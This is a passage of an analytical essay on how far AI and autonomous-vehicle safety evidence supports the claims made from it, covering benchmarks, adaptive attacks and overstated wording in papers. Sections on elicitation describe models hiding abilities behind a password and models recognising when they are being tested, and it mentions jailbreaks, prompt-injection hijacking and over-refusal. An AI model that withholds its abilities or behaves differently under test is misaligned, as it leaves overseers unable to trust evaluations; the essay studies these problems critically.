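| Safer than a sober, attentive person | No | The comparison includes drunk and distracted drivers |
| Safe enough to put on the road | No | Waymo makes this case separately, before it releases each version |

Waymo discloses nearly all of these limits in its explanations of its data. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, also supports the main finding. It found that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police.

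The company's publicity is less careful. In a post of 24 September 2026, Waymo wrote that "the data is unequivocal: at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. But 841 is an estimate, not a minimum. It is the number of crashes human drivers would have had minus the number Waymo's cars had, and "at least" refers only to the assumption that each crash would have injured one or more people. To estimate the human figure, Waymo increased the number of police-reported crashes to allow for the 32% of injury crashes thought to go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%, but the number of avoided crashes would fall to roughly 510. The correction is reasonable, and the cars have very probably prevented hundreds of injuries.

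Crash rates also leave out some kinds of harm. Yarin and Anand, who both worked on safety at Lyft, argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (2026) that a ride can go badly wrong for the passenger without the car hitting anything. Humanoid Liability lists more than 20 violations involving school buses in Austin that preceded a software recall in December 2025. A car that illegally passes a school bus adds nothing to the crash rate unless it hits someone.

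### Why random tests say little about attackers

An attacker who searches for a manoeuvre that will make a driverless car crash can be far more likely to find it than other drivers, who rarely search and would usually find it only by bad luck.

We can measure this in the earlier example of randomized smoothing. The network gave the same answer for 99% of the noisy copies, but the certified radius was only 1.16. If the boundary between the two answers is flat, it is 1.16 from the original picture. The noise typically moves the picture about 194, or 167 times as far, but nearly all of that movement is parallel to the boundary. An attacker who knows the right direction can reach the boundary by moving the picture 1.16.

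Defences for image classifiers have repeatedly passed their developers' tests and then failed against new attacks. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and defeated all ten with attacks designed for them.

A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. The usual attacks calculate how the network's scores respond to a tiny change in each pixel (the gradient), then change the pixels in whichever direction most helps the attack. Seven of the nine defences relied on making that calculation useless, for example by adding a step that responds to small changes in jumps or at random. Adversarial examples still existed, but the standard attacks could no longer find them. Athalye and colleagues built attacks that avoided this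 problem and defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

Researchers came to generally accept that they should test a defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of how the defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 defences from major conferences whose inventors had tried to test them this way, and got past all 13. They picked the cases for their teaching value, so the result isn't an estimate of how often published defences fail. It does show that having tried adaptive attacks is weak evidence that a defence works, even in papers that passed peer review at the best venues.

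*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models against adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

Most inventors of these defences were not careless. Someone who has spent months building a defence is badly placed to spend months more trying to break it, and an attack may fail because it is a poor attack. The rule of three doesn't help here, because a thousand failed attempts with the same attack are close to a single test of that attack. A paper can fairly claim that certain attacks failed, given a stated amount of effort and knowledge of the defence. To claim "robust to attack", it needs either a certificate, which covers every change within its radius, or a long record of capable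 outsiders trying and failing to break the defence.

### "The model did not do it"

Some safety evaluations test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer system. The reassuring result is that the model fails the task, but this doesn't prove that it can't do it. The model may have failed because the testers gave it a poor prompt, too little time or the wrong tools, or because it refused. Getting a model to show the most it can do is called elicitation, and weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.

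*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes an artificial version of this problem. The researchers trained models to perform like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, so a tester without the password would see only the weak performance. Further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden ability in full, so a determined tester has a decent chance of finding it. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that the technique may be unreliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, as might happen with abilities beyond those of human experts.

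A model that fails all 100 independent attempts at a task could still have a 3% success rate. At that rate, a user who can try another 100 times and recognise a success would have a 95% chance of getting at least one. Whether 3% is low enough depends on how many attempts the user can make.

A different problem arises if the model can tell that it is in a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish evaluations from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The score was how often a model rated a randomly chosen evaluation as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest models, scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts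 of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats.

The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked to, which doesn't show that they notice unprompted or behave differently as a result. But models have improved a great deal since then, so 0.83 is probably too low for current ones.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind won't help. Suppose it passes all 1,000 test prompts but recognises 950 of them as tests. Only the other 50 show how it behaves in real use, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 6%. The developer usually doesn't know how many prompts the model recognised, so can't calculate the right limit.

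Evaluations are still useful. When a test finds a failure, these objections don't matter much, because the failure has happened and the developer can study it. The objections apply to clean results, and the best reply to them is to state what the result depends on. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should require developers to identify and defend their main assumptions, for example that they have considered all the serious threats, that the test tasks are a good substitute for the real ones and that the elicitation was strong enough. They think that developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions, and that development should stop if the justification is inadequate. One can accept the demand for openness without agreeing that development should stop.

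A developer could, for instance, draw 1,000 requests at random from last month's real traffic, run the new model on them and have people grade the answers. If the graders find no failures, and a separate check shows that they catch at least 90% of failures, the developer can report with 95% confidence that the model fails on at most 0.33% of such requests. This holds if next month's users resemble last month's and the model behaves the same on replayed requests as on live ones. It doesn't cover attackers. The claim is far less impressive than "no failures in 1,000 tests", but readers can check most of it and know what to ask about the rest.

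## Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

The 0.33% limit in that example applies only to what the graders counted as a failure. If they marked only answers that contained instructions for a crime, the model could have given dangerous medical advice throughout the month and still passed. This is a problem of construct validity, which is how well a test measures the quality it is named after. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and safety is similar.

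Most published safety scores come from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examine one on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University. Getting from "safety" to a number there takes several steps:

1. People want to know whether a model is safe.
2. Nobody can measure that directly, so researchers test whether the model refuses harmful requests.
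3. They choose a set of prompts. HarmBench, one of the five sets on the leaderboard, has 400.
4. Two other language models act as judges and grade each answer on a five-point scale.
5. A program averages the grades into one HarmBench score, then averages that with the scores from the other sets.

The final number can be a correct average of the grades and still be little help in answering the question in step 1, because information can be lost at every step.

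### Refusal as a stand-in for safety

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect refusal score, so some benchmarks test for over-refusal with harmless requests that sound harmful. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models with better refusal scores tended to have worse over-refusal scores. Some of the apparent safety on refusal benchmarks is therefore probably just reluctance to answer.

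A model can also score as safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm tests whether an agent, meaning a model that can use tools, carries out harmful multi-step tasks. The score depends on how much of the task the agent completes, so an agent that tries to commit fraud and fails counts as safe.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on AgentHarm and two other agent-safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89 out of 1. But it resisted only 32% of attempts to hijack it with instructions planted in the material it was reading. When judging records of other agents' behaviour, it recognised only 4% of the harmless ones as harmless. The benchmarks test different behaviours, so they can rank models differently without any of them being wrong. But a developer could easily choose a different model depending on which "agent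 safety" score they used.

### Which requests, and how many of each

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. It found that 143 (68%) rely on single exchanges of one prompt and one answer, so they can't detect a model that refuses at first but complies after ten messages. It also found that 170 (81%) test only for risks that the designers had listed in advance.

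The mix of prompts matters too. Averaging over prompts treats each one as equally important, although people make some requests far more often than others. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse a type of request by how common that type is in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused 97.8% of one benchmark's prompts about self-harm and 84.8% of those asking for sexual content. In a large collection of real chats, these topics made up 0.05% and 5.93% of queries. Multiplying gives about 11 unrefused requests per million queries for self-harm and about 9,000 per million for sexual content. (The published table gives a much lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

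Weighting benchmark results by how often each type of request occurs in real use assumes that models fail on real requests as often as on benchmark prompts. It also ignores severity, and one bad answer to a suicidal teenager may well matter more than thousands of explicit stories. Weighting by frequency therefore isn't neutral, and neither is simply counting prompts. Both depend on a choice about what the average should represent, even if the benchmark's designers make that choice by default.

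### One set of answers, five graders

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the effect of the prompts from the effect of the grading. They split each of five benchmarks into its prompts and its grading method, which consists of a judge model, its instructions and a threshold. They then used every method to grade the answers that 13 openly available models gave to every set of prompts. Each model answered each prompt only once, so all five methods graded the same answers.

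The results for one set of prompts, ForbiddenQuestions, show how much the grading can matter:

| Grading method | What counts towards "unsafe" | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions (its own) | Giving some kind of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | Not refusing, and being specific and convincing | about 45% |
| HarmEval | Raising an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Scoring 4 or 5 out of 5 for violating a usage policy | about 29% |
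| JailbreakBench | Containing specific harmful details | about 12% |

Graders can reasonably disagree about what counts as an unsafe response. Suppose someone asks how surveillance cameras can be used to obtain private information, and the model explains the general idea without giving instructions. One grader counts any substantial explanation as unsafe, while another counts only usable steps. They would score this response differently, but a paper would report either result as the model's "unsafe rate".

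Across the whole experiment, changing the grading method shifted a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points for grading and 9.9 for prompts. But the pattern held for only 8 of the 13 models (p = 0.05). Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive, though their abstract omits that caution. The design also can't separate the effects of the judge model, its instructions and the threshold.

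Desai and colleagues found something similar using a different method. They studied what makes two benchmarks rank models alike, using benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. A shared format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a language model, predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did.

Agreement between benchmarks also depends on the type of harm. If benchmarks that test for "privacy" violations measure the same thing, they should rank models similarly on privacy, or at least more similarly than a single benchmark ranks them across unrelated harms. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared these two kinds of agreement for ten types of harm, using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For fraud, different benchmarks agreed slightly more (0.84) than one benchmark did across harms (0.81). For privacy, the figures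 were 0.29 and 0.69, so a model's privacy ranking depended heavily on which benchmark was used.

Only four types of harm passed this test, three of them by less than 0.01. Khan and Hadfield-Menell conclude that construct validity "holds for concrete harm categories", which is too strong a claim for margins this small. Earlier in the paper, they describe the analysis as exploratory and say that it does not test whether construct validity holds. The failures are more convincing than the passes because the gaps for privacy, political campaigning and hate are all above 0.3.

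### What an average can hide

About a quarter of HarmBench's prompts ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. The others are harmful requests, some direct and some set in a longer context. If each of the 398 prompts that Stewart and colleagues analysed counts as a pass or a fail, a model that refuses all 298 harmful requests but reproduces all 100 copyrighted texts scores 75%. A model that reproduces none of the texts but complies with 100 of the harmful requests gets the same score.

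Stewart and colleagues used the results of 81 models on HELM Safety to run two tests of whether a single tendency to refuse could explain the scores. In the first, they hid a fifth of the passes and fails and predicted them from the rest. One kind of statistical model gave each AI model a single number for its tendency to refuse and each prompt its own difficulty. Another gave each AI model three numbers, one each for direct requests, requests in context and copyright.

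The best version with a single number had a log-loss of 0.322 on its predictions, and the version with three numbers had 0.258 (lower is better). This means the first gave a probability of about 72% to what actually happened, and the second about 77%, as geometric averages. The version with three numbers had the lower loss in all five repetitions.

Copyright accounts for much of the gap, which makes sense because whether a model can reproduce a text depends largely on what it memorised in training. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright prompts, using two numbers still beat using one, but only by 0.278 to 0.293. The true gap may be smaller, because the single-number version they used for this comparison was the weakest of their three on the full data. There is therefore a strong case against combining copyright with the other prompts, but a weaker one against combining direct and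 contextual requests.

The second test compared developers. If HarmBench measures a single tendency, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same overall tendency to refuse should be equally likely to pass any given prompt. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models and found 13 prompts where the pass rates differed by more than chance would explain. When they matched the models on their tendency to refuse each of the three types of prompt separately, only one such prompt remained.

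So most of the apparent differences between the developers on particular prompts may have come from combining unlike things. Stewart and colleagues warn that the finer matching can also hide real differences, because it relies on the same prompts it is meant to check. Both tests used one release of the leaderboard and its two judges, and HarmBench's original grading method could give different results.

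HarmBench also affects the leaderboard more than being one of five sets would suggest. HELM Safety's three other sets of harmful requests hardly distinguish between current models, because the average pass rates on them are between 92% and 94%. Such saturation is common. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks of all kinds.

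An average can be useful even if it combines several different qualities. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn's condition that need not be correlated. An average of different harms could also be useful if its designers could justify which harms they included and how they weighted them. But it is hard to see why copyright should make up a quarter of a measure of how readily a model refuses dangerous requests.

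Other summary scores can mislead too. In the R-Judge benchmark, a model labels records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, is right 52.7% of the time, and gets an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that this beats five of the 21 real models they tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

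### Definitions and margins of error

Benchmark designers could deal with many of these problems by defining what they want to measure and reporting how uncertain their results are. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) checked how often they do this. For the study, 29 experts reviewed the 445 papers found in a search of six leading conferences' proceedings up to 2024 that presented a benchmark for language models.

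Of these papers, 78% defined the quality they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured that quality, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Even on a fairly large benchmark of 400 prompts, a pass rate of 67% has a margin of error of nearly five percentage points. That margin accounts for the choice of prompts but not the choice of judge.

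These figures describe language-model benchmarks in general, most of which have nothing to do with safety. They leave out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. When two experts reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 79 (38%) based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or standard. Most scored each answer as a pass or a fail, so a crude joke and a recipe for a nerve agent count the same if both fail. Only 36 distinguished degrees of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. Yu and colleagues coded the papers by hand and treat their counts as indicative.

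Better grounding would help less than one might hope. All five benchmarks in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment took their types of harm from the usage policies of major AI companies, yet their graders rated anywhere from 12% to 97% of the same answers unsafe. A policy against helping people violate someone's privacy doesn't settle whether a general explanation counts as help.

### Safety scores and general capability

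In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) raised the concern that many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, then checked how closely results on each safety benchmark correlated with those scores.

The rank correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Mathematics scores on the two main American college entrance exams correlate about as strongly. A company could train a larger model, see both benchmark scores rise and announce progress on safety without having worked on it. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing".

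Ren and colleagues found, however, that more capable models did worse on a test of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user (a correlation of −0.67), and that scores on some tests of bias were only weakly related to capability. They concluded that intuition is a poor guide to which benchmarks correlate with capability, so designers should measure the correlation.

Later studies of newer models found a more complicated pattern. Desai and colleagues found that scores for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with scores on other benchmarks of the same property. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models looked less safe.

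Wang and colleagues found that a model's knowledge, measured by two standard exams, correlated at 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks but at only 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). When they roughly doubled the number of models, the correlation with jailbreak resistance rose to 0.34, so neither estimate of it is very reliable. Two safety benchmarks also appeared to trade off against each other among seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but not among 18 (0.02). A correlation across so few models can easily result from which ones the researchers happened to choose.

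A safety measure can be valid even if it correlates strongly and reliably with capability. A model that knows more pharmacology will recommend fewer dangerous doses, so scores on a good test of dosing advice should rise with knowledge. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, although such systems could also do more harm if used maliciously. They add that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good. Scores assigned by coin toss, for example, would be unrelated to both capability and safety.

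The correlation with capability undermines claims about why a safety score improved. A company can still report that its new model recommends fewer dangerous doses than the old one. But to credit a new safety technique for the improvement, it has to compare equally capable models with and without the technique.

A correlation is also a good reason to read the questions. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes an item in which Maria and John often go to the gym together and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ is more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to other measures of bias. Safe dosing advice depends partly on knowledge, but bad reasoning is not a form of prejudice, so the correlation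 is a problem for BBQ. This matters because companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias for new models.

A benchmark that measures something beyond knowledge may still not measure safety. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test after adjusting for knowledge. Both test whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so the correlation is evidence that they measure something beyond knowledge, but not that either measures safety in general. Because the study covered 19 models from only eight developers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.97.

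### What a benchmark result licenses

Wang and colleagues follow a common view in psychology that validity belongs to a particular use of a score, not to the test itself. On this view, a benchmark can be good enough for one decision and useless for another.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell, for example, ranked the 13 models under each combination of prompts and grading, leaving out the one grader that rated nearly everything unsafe. Gemma-2-9B was always among the three safest models, and two models whose refusals had been deliberately removed were always among the four least safe, so every combination ranked Gemma as safer than either of them. But a model adapted for finance moved across nine places in the ranking as the combination changed. For models like this, a single benchmark can't show which of two is safer, and buyers are more likely to be choosing between models in the middle of the ranking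 than between the extremes.

A benchmark result can be used to compare particular models on the behaviour tested, with the prompts and judge used. A fair report of HarmBench results might be that model A complied with 8 of the 199 direct harmful requests and model B with 30, according to two named judge models and a stated threshold. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, and other researchers could check whether it holds with a different judge.

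The developer would need more evidence to conclude that A is safer than B for the public. It would have to show that A also does better in long conversations, on the requests people actually make, and against people who adapt their prompts to it, and that A doesn't do so by refusing harmless questions. The developer would also need some reason to think A behaves the same way when it doesn't detect a test.

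## How wording comes to exceed results

Suppose a developer finds that model A complied with fewer of a benchmark's harmful requests than model B did, then writes in the abstract that model A is safer. The developer has claimed more than the result supports. Medical researchers have studied this kind of overstatement for longer than AI researchers have, and they have better evidence about it.

### Spin in clinical trials

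A well-reported clinical trial identifies a primary outcome, the main effect the researchers set out to measure, such as survival after a year. If chance could easily explain the difference between the treated and untreated patients, the result is not statistically significant, and the trial hasn't shown that the treatment works. Readers can check the paper's conclusions against that result.

Researchers use the word "spin" for reporting that makes a treatment look beneficial when the main result doesn't show a benefit, whatever the motive. Suppose a cancer drug doesn't extend survival, but the abstract recommends it because patients under 60 slept better. Every statement in the abstract may be true, but a hurried doctor could still get the wrong impression.

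Boutron and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, went through 616 trial reports published in December 2006. They found 72 with a clear primary outcome and a non-significant result, and looked for spin in each part of the paper. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* gives similar figures for 93 trials in heart medicine:

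| Part of the paper | Spin in the 72 trials from 2006 | Spin in the 93 cardiovascular trials |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 18% | 11% |
| Results in the abstract | 38% | 41% |
| Conclusions in the abstract | 58% | 48% |
| Conclusions in the main text | 50% | 54% |

Both studies covered only trials that had failed on their main outcome, where the temptation to spin the results is probably greatest, so these percentages don't describe medicine as a whole. The rates also depend on who is judging. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* points out that it can be hard to tell a full account of the results from an attempt to mislead.

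*Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014) reports a randomised experiment on whether spin changes what readers believe. Researchers took abstracts with spin in their conclusions, all from cancer trials with non-significant main results, and rewrote them without the spin. They gave 150 clinicians an original abstract and another 150 a rewritten one. The clinicians who read the originals rated the treatment, on average, 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10.

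The effect is modest and uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 1.35. But the participants had all published or run trials or reviewed grant applications, so spin seems to influence even experienced readers. They also rated the trials with spin as less rigorous, by 0.59 points, so they may have noticed that something was wrong without fully correcting for it.

Exaggerations in science news that are often blamed on journalists can already be present in the press release. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the underlying papers and 668 news stories. They looked for stronger advice than the paper gave, correlations presented as causes, and animal results applied to people. Exaggerated news strongly tended to follow press releases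 with similar exaggerations, according to the summary in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019). Scientists approve these press releases, as Sumner and colleagues (2016) note in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, so they can stop some of the exaggeration before it reaches journalists.

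### What researchers have measured in machine learning

The early evidence in machine learning was mostly examples. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticised "mathiness", a term they took from the economist Paul Romer for mixing words and symbols so loosely that readers can't tell which claims the mathematics supports. One form is the spurious theorem, which lends authority to an experiment without supporting its main claim. Their best-known example is the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks. It includes a convergence theorem for convex problems, which have no misleading local optima, but the paper is mainly about non-convex problems. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong, although the method works well in practice.

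Lipton and Steinhardt took examples from their own papers and from established researchers they admired, to avoid singling out students. The examples show that these habits exist at the top of the field, but not how common they are.

*State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) examines the claim that a model is the best yet, which often appears in more than 30% of a major conference's abstracts. The usual evidence is the highest average score over several tasks. Suppose model A scores 80 on four tasks and 100 on a fifth, while model B scores 82 on all five. A has the higher average, 84 against 82, but only because of the fifth task, and B scores higher on the other four.

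Oh compared pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards and checked whether the model with the better average also met three conditions. Its lead had to be more than negligible compared with the variation between tasks, it had to win on more than 60% of the tasks, and it had to stay ahead without the fifth of the tasks that helped it most. In more than half of the comparisons, it failed at least one condition. This shows how often "state of the art" would be a weak claim, but Oh analysed rankings rather than the text of papers and so didn't measure how often papers made that claim.

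In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) collected 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. The experiments alone don't support such conclusions, though they may still be true.

*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained models to score how far a claim goes beyond the evidence in the same paper, from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). The dataset contained 10,641 claims from 872 machine-learning papers. In a demonstration with the evidence held fixed, a claim to "formally prove" that certain quantities converge scored 0.85, because the evidence was experimental, while a version beginning "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1. Language models produced the training scores, and agreement with two human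 experts on a sample of 30 claims was decent (0.62, where 1 is perfect), so the tool is probably better at flagging sentences for a second look than at settling disputes.

*Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026) found that sensational words in abstracts at NeurIPS, a leading conference, rose from 1.10 to 1.69 per hundred between 2015 and 2024. Counting such words can't distinguish a boast from an accurate description of a big result. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025) tried to separate the two. For each of 8,485 submissions to another conference, ICLR, a language model wrote 30 abstracts from the same methods and results, in styles ranging from cautious to visionary. Another model then judged whether the real abstract made stronger claims than each of these.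 By this measure, boldness declined slightly from 2018 to 2022 and rose sharply after 2023.

These studies show that wording often exceeds results in related kinds of paper, but none of them examines safety guarantees, so we can't use them to estimate what share of papers with "provable" or "certified" in the title overclaim. The rate could be lower, because a theorem has to state its assumptions somewhere, or higher, because few readers can check whether the theorem covers the system in the experiments.

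### Causes, with and without evidence

The evidence is weak for the usual explanation, that competition for acceptance favours bold papers over timid ones. Qiu and colleagues found practically no correlation between an abstract's boldness and its reviewers' scores (−0.015). Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, studied 15,328 papers in *Nature Communications* and found that promotional language went with more favourable reviews, but only for highly novel papers. The journal had accepted every paper in their sample, so they couldn't test whether such language helps a paper get accepted.

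Competition for attention has more support as a cause. Among papers with similar reviewer scores, topics and dates, Qiu and colleagues found that one extra point of boldness, on scores running from about −4.7 to 4.5, was associated with about 24 more citations. An extra point from reviewers was associated with about 89 more. Bolder abstracts also got more media mentions. These are correlations, and bold authors may also promote their work harder in other ways. In the British studies, however, exaggerated press releases didn't appear to attract more news coverage.

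Authors may believe that boldness helps their papers even when it doesn't. Lipton recalls that early in his doctorate, an experienced colleague advised him to add more equations to a paper because reviewers take them as a sign of depth. Lipton and Steinhardt also suspect that the field's rapid growth has left too few experienced reviewers, and that investors and the press encourage exaggeration, but they label all of this as speculation.

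Lack of space can't explain most of the spin in medical papers. Authors have plenty of room in the main text, yet the conclusions there had spin in about half of the trials, similar to the share in the abstracts. Space may matter more for conditions that authors leave out than for results they overstate, but the studies described here don't test this.

Many readers never get past the abstract, so a correction on page nine reaches few people, though that doesn't make anyone exaggerate. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this reading habit explains why boldness predicts citations but not review scores, since reviewers are supposed to read the whole paper. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

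AI writing tools may be a newer cause. Qiu and colleagues sorted 2,000 recent abstracts into ten groups by boldness and estimated how much of the text in each group came from a language model. The estimate was 9.0% for the most cautious group and 20.9% for the boldest. To check that their detector didn't mistake bold writing for machine writing, they ran it on older papers, where it reported almost no AI use however bold the abstract. They write in their abstract that the tools "largely" drove the recent increase, but in the body of the paper they say the increase is "more consistent with" the spread of these tools than with a separate change in authors' behaviour. The more cautious wording better fits the evidence, which is a correlation across ten groups.

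AI can also produce mismatches unrelated to tone. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that, of 53 numbers in papers by AI research agents that the evidence did not support, 47 were real results from the wrong place, such as a different experiment or measure. A reader who looks only for invented figures would miss these.

### Six words with two meanings

An author can also mislead people without exaggerating at all, by using a technical term that has an everyday meaning. Lipton and Steinhardt call these terms suggestive definitions, because they bring in connotations that nobody has argued for. Guarantees are full of them:

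| Word | Technical sense | What an outsider may hear |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | A computation has shown that a property holds for a given input or system | An authority has inspected the product and approved it |
| Provable | The claim follows from stated assumptions, often for a simplified system | The claim is beyond doubt |
| Verified | A proof or a verifier has shown that a system, or a model of it, meets a specification | Somebody has checked that it works |
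| Robust | The answer stays the same under a defined set of changes | It copes with rough conditions |
| Safe | A defined cost stays within a limit, or a model passes certain tests | It won't hurt anyone |
| Guarantee | A statement that holds if its assumptions do | A promise, with somebody answerable if it fails |

The right-hand column is informed guesswork. Cullen and colleagues have called for research on what users expect when they read "guarantee", and similar research would be useful for the other five words.

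"Certified" is probably the most misleading of them. When an aviation authority certifies an aircraft, officials have examined evidence about the whole machine, and they can withdraw the certificate if problems emerge. A program that certifies a photograph has only calculated a distance within which the label won't change. The label may be wrong, and nobody has approved it. Both senses could easily apply to the same product, such as a "certified" system for recognising road signs that a supplier offers to a carmaker.

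A customer who takes "guarantee" in both its commercial and mathematical senses will expect more than either provides. A manufacturer that guarantees a washing machine for five years promises to repair it if it breaks, but the machine may still break. A mathematical guarantee rules out a failure completely as long as its assumptions hold, but if one of them is false, nobody owes the user anything.

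Calling a system "verified" leaves out whether its specification was any good. Engineers use a separate word, validation, for checking that a product does what its users need, but people outside the profession rarely make that distinction. "Robust" leaves out which changes the system can withstand, so a buyer may think of fog and dirty lenses when the paper is about tiny adjustments to pixels.

"Safe" is what Lipton and Steinhardt, following Marvin Minsky, call a suitcase word, one that packs several ideas together. In the papers described earlier, it can mean a low average cost, no collision within the next few seconds, or a refusal to answer. Researchers can appear to disagree about whether a system is safe when they are measuring different things. They can also appear to have solved a hard problem by giving its name to an easier one. Lipton and Steinhardt give the example of "reading comprehension",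 once a grand challenge of AI, which came to mean accuracy on particular datasets.

Regulators and customers also read safety papers, and suggestive technical terms can mislead them. Lipton and Steinhardt describe a similar problem in fairness research, where authors borrowed legal terms such as "disparate impact" for simple statistics. They think this misinformed policymakers about how easy it is to build ethical requirements into software. Defenders of suggestive terms say that specialists need short names and know what they mean, which seems fair for a paper that only specialists read. The terms are also awkward to change, because once a word has a technical meaning, a later author must either repeat it or confuse colleagues with a new one.

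Stating what a model is certified against removes most of the ambiguity. "Certified against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value" is clumsy, but readers are unlikely to mistake it for government approval.

### How a proof loses its conditions

The Viper microprocessor was only partially proved correct, but its sales leaflet left out that qualification. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) traces how other researchers cite a more recent argument about what language models can learn. Although the argument is not about safety, researchers who cite it drop its conditions in the same way.

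In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Bowman finds the proof convincing under some mainstream definitions of "meaning" but not others. The proof holds if meaning is a relation between language and something outside language, because the system never has access to what is outside. On that definition, a program could translate perfectly, using a rich internal model of the world, and still have learned no meaning. So the proof doesn't imply that language models will do badly at any task that takes place entirely in text.

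| Version | What it asserts | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| The argument | If meaning links language to things outside it, training on text alone can't teach meaning | |
| The central claim, as Bowman quotes it | Training on text alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning" | The definition of meaning |
| Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021) | Learning meaning from text alone is impossible, which is a reason to try a new training technique | The fact that no technique can help if the model still sees only text |
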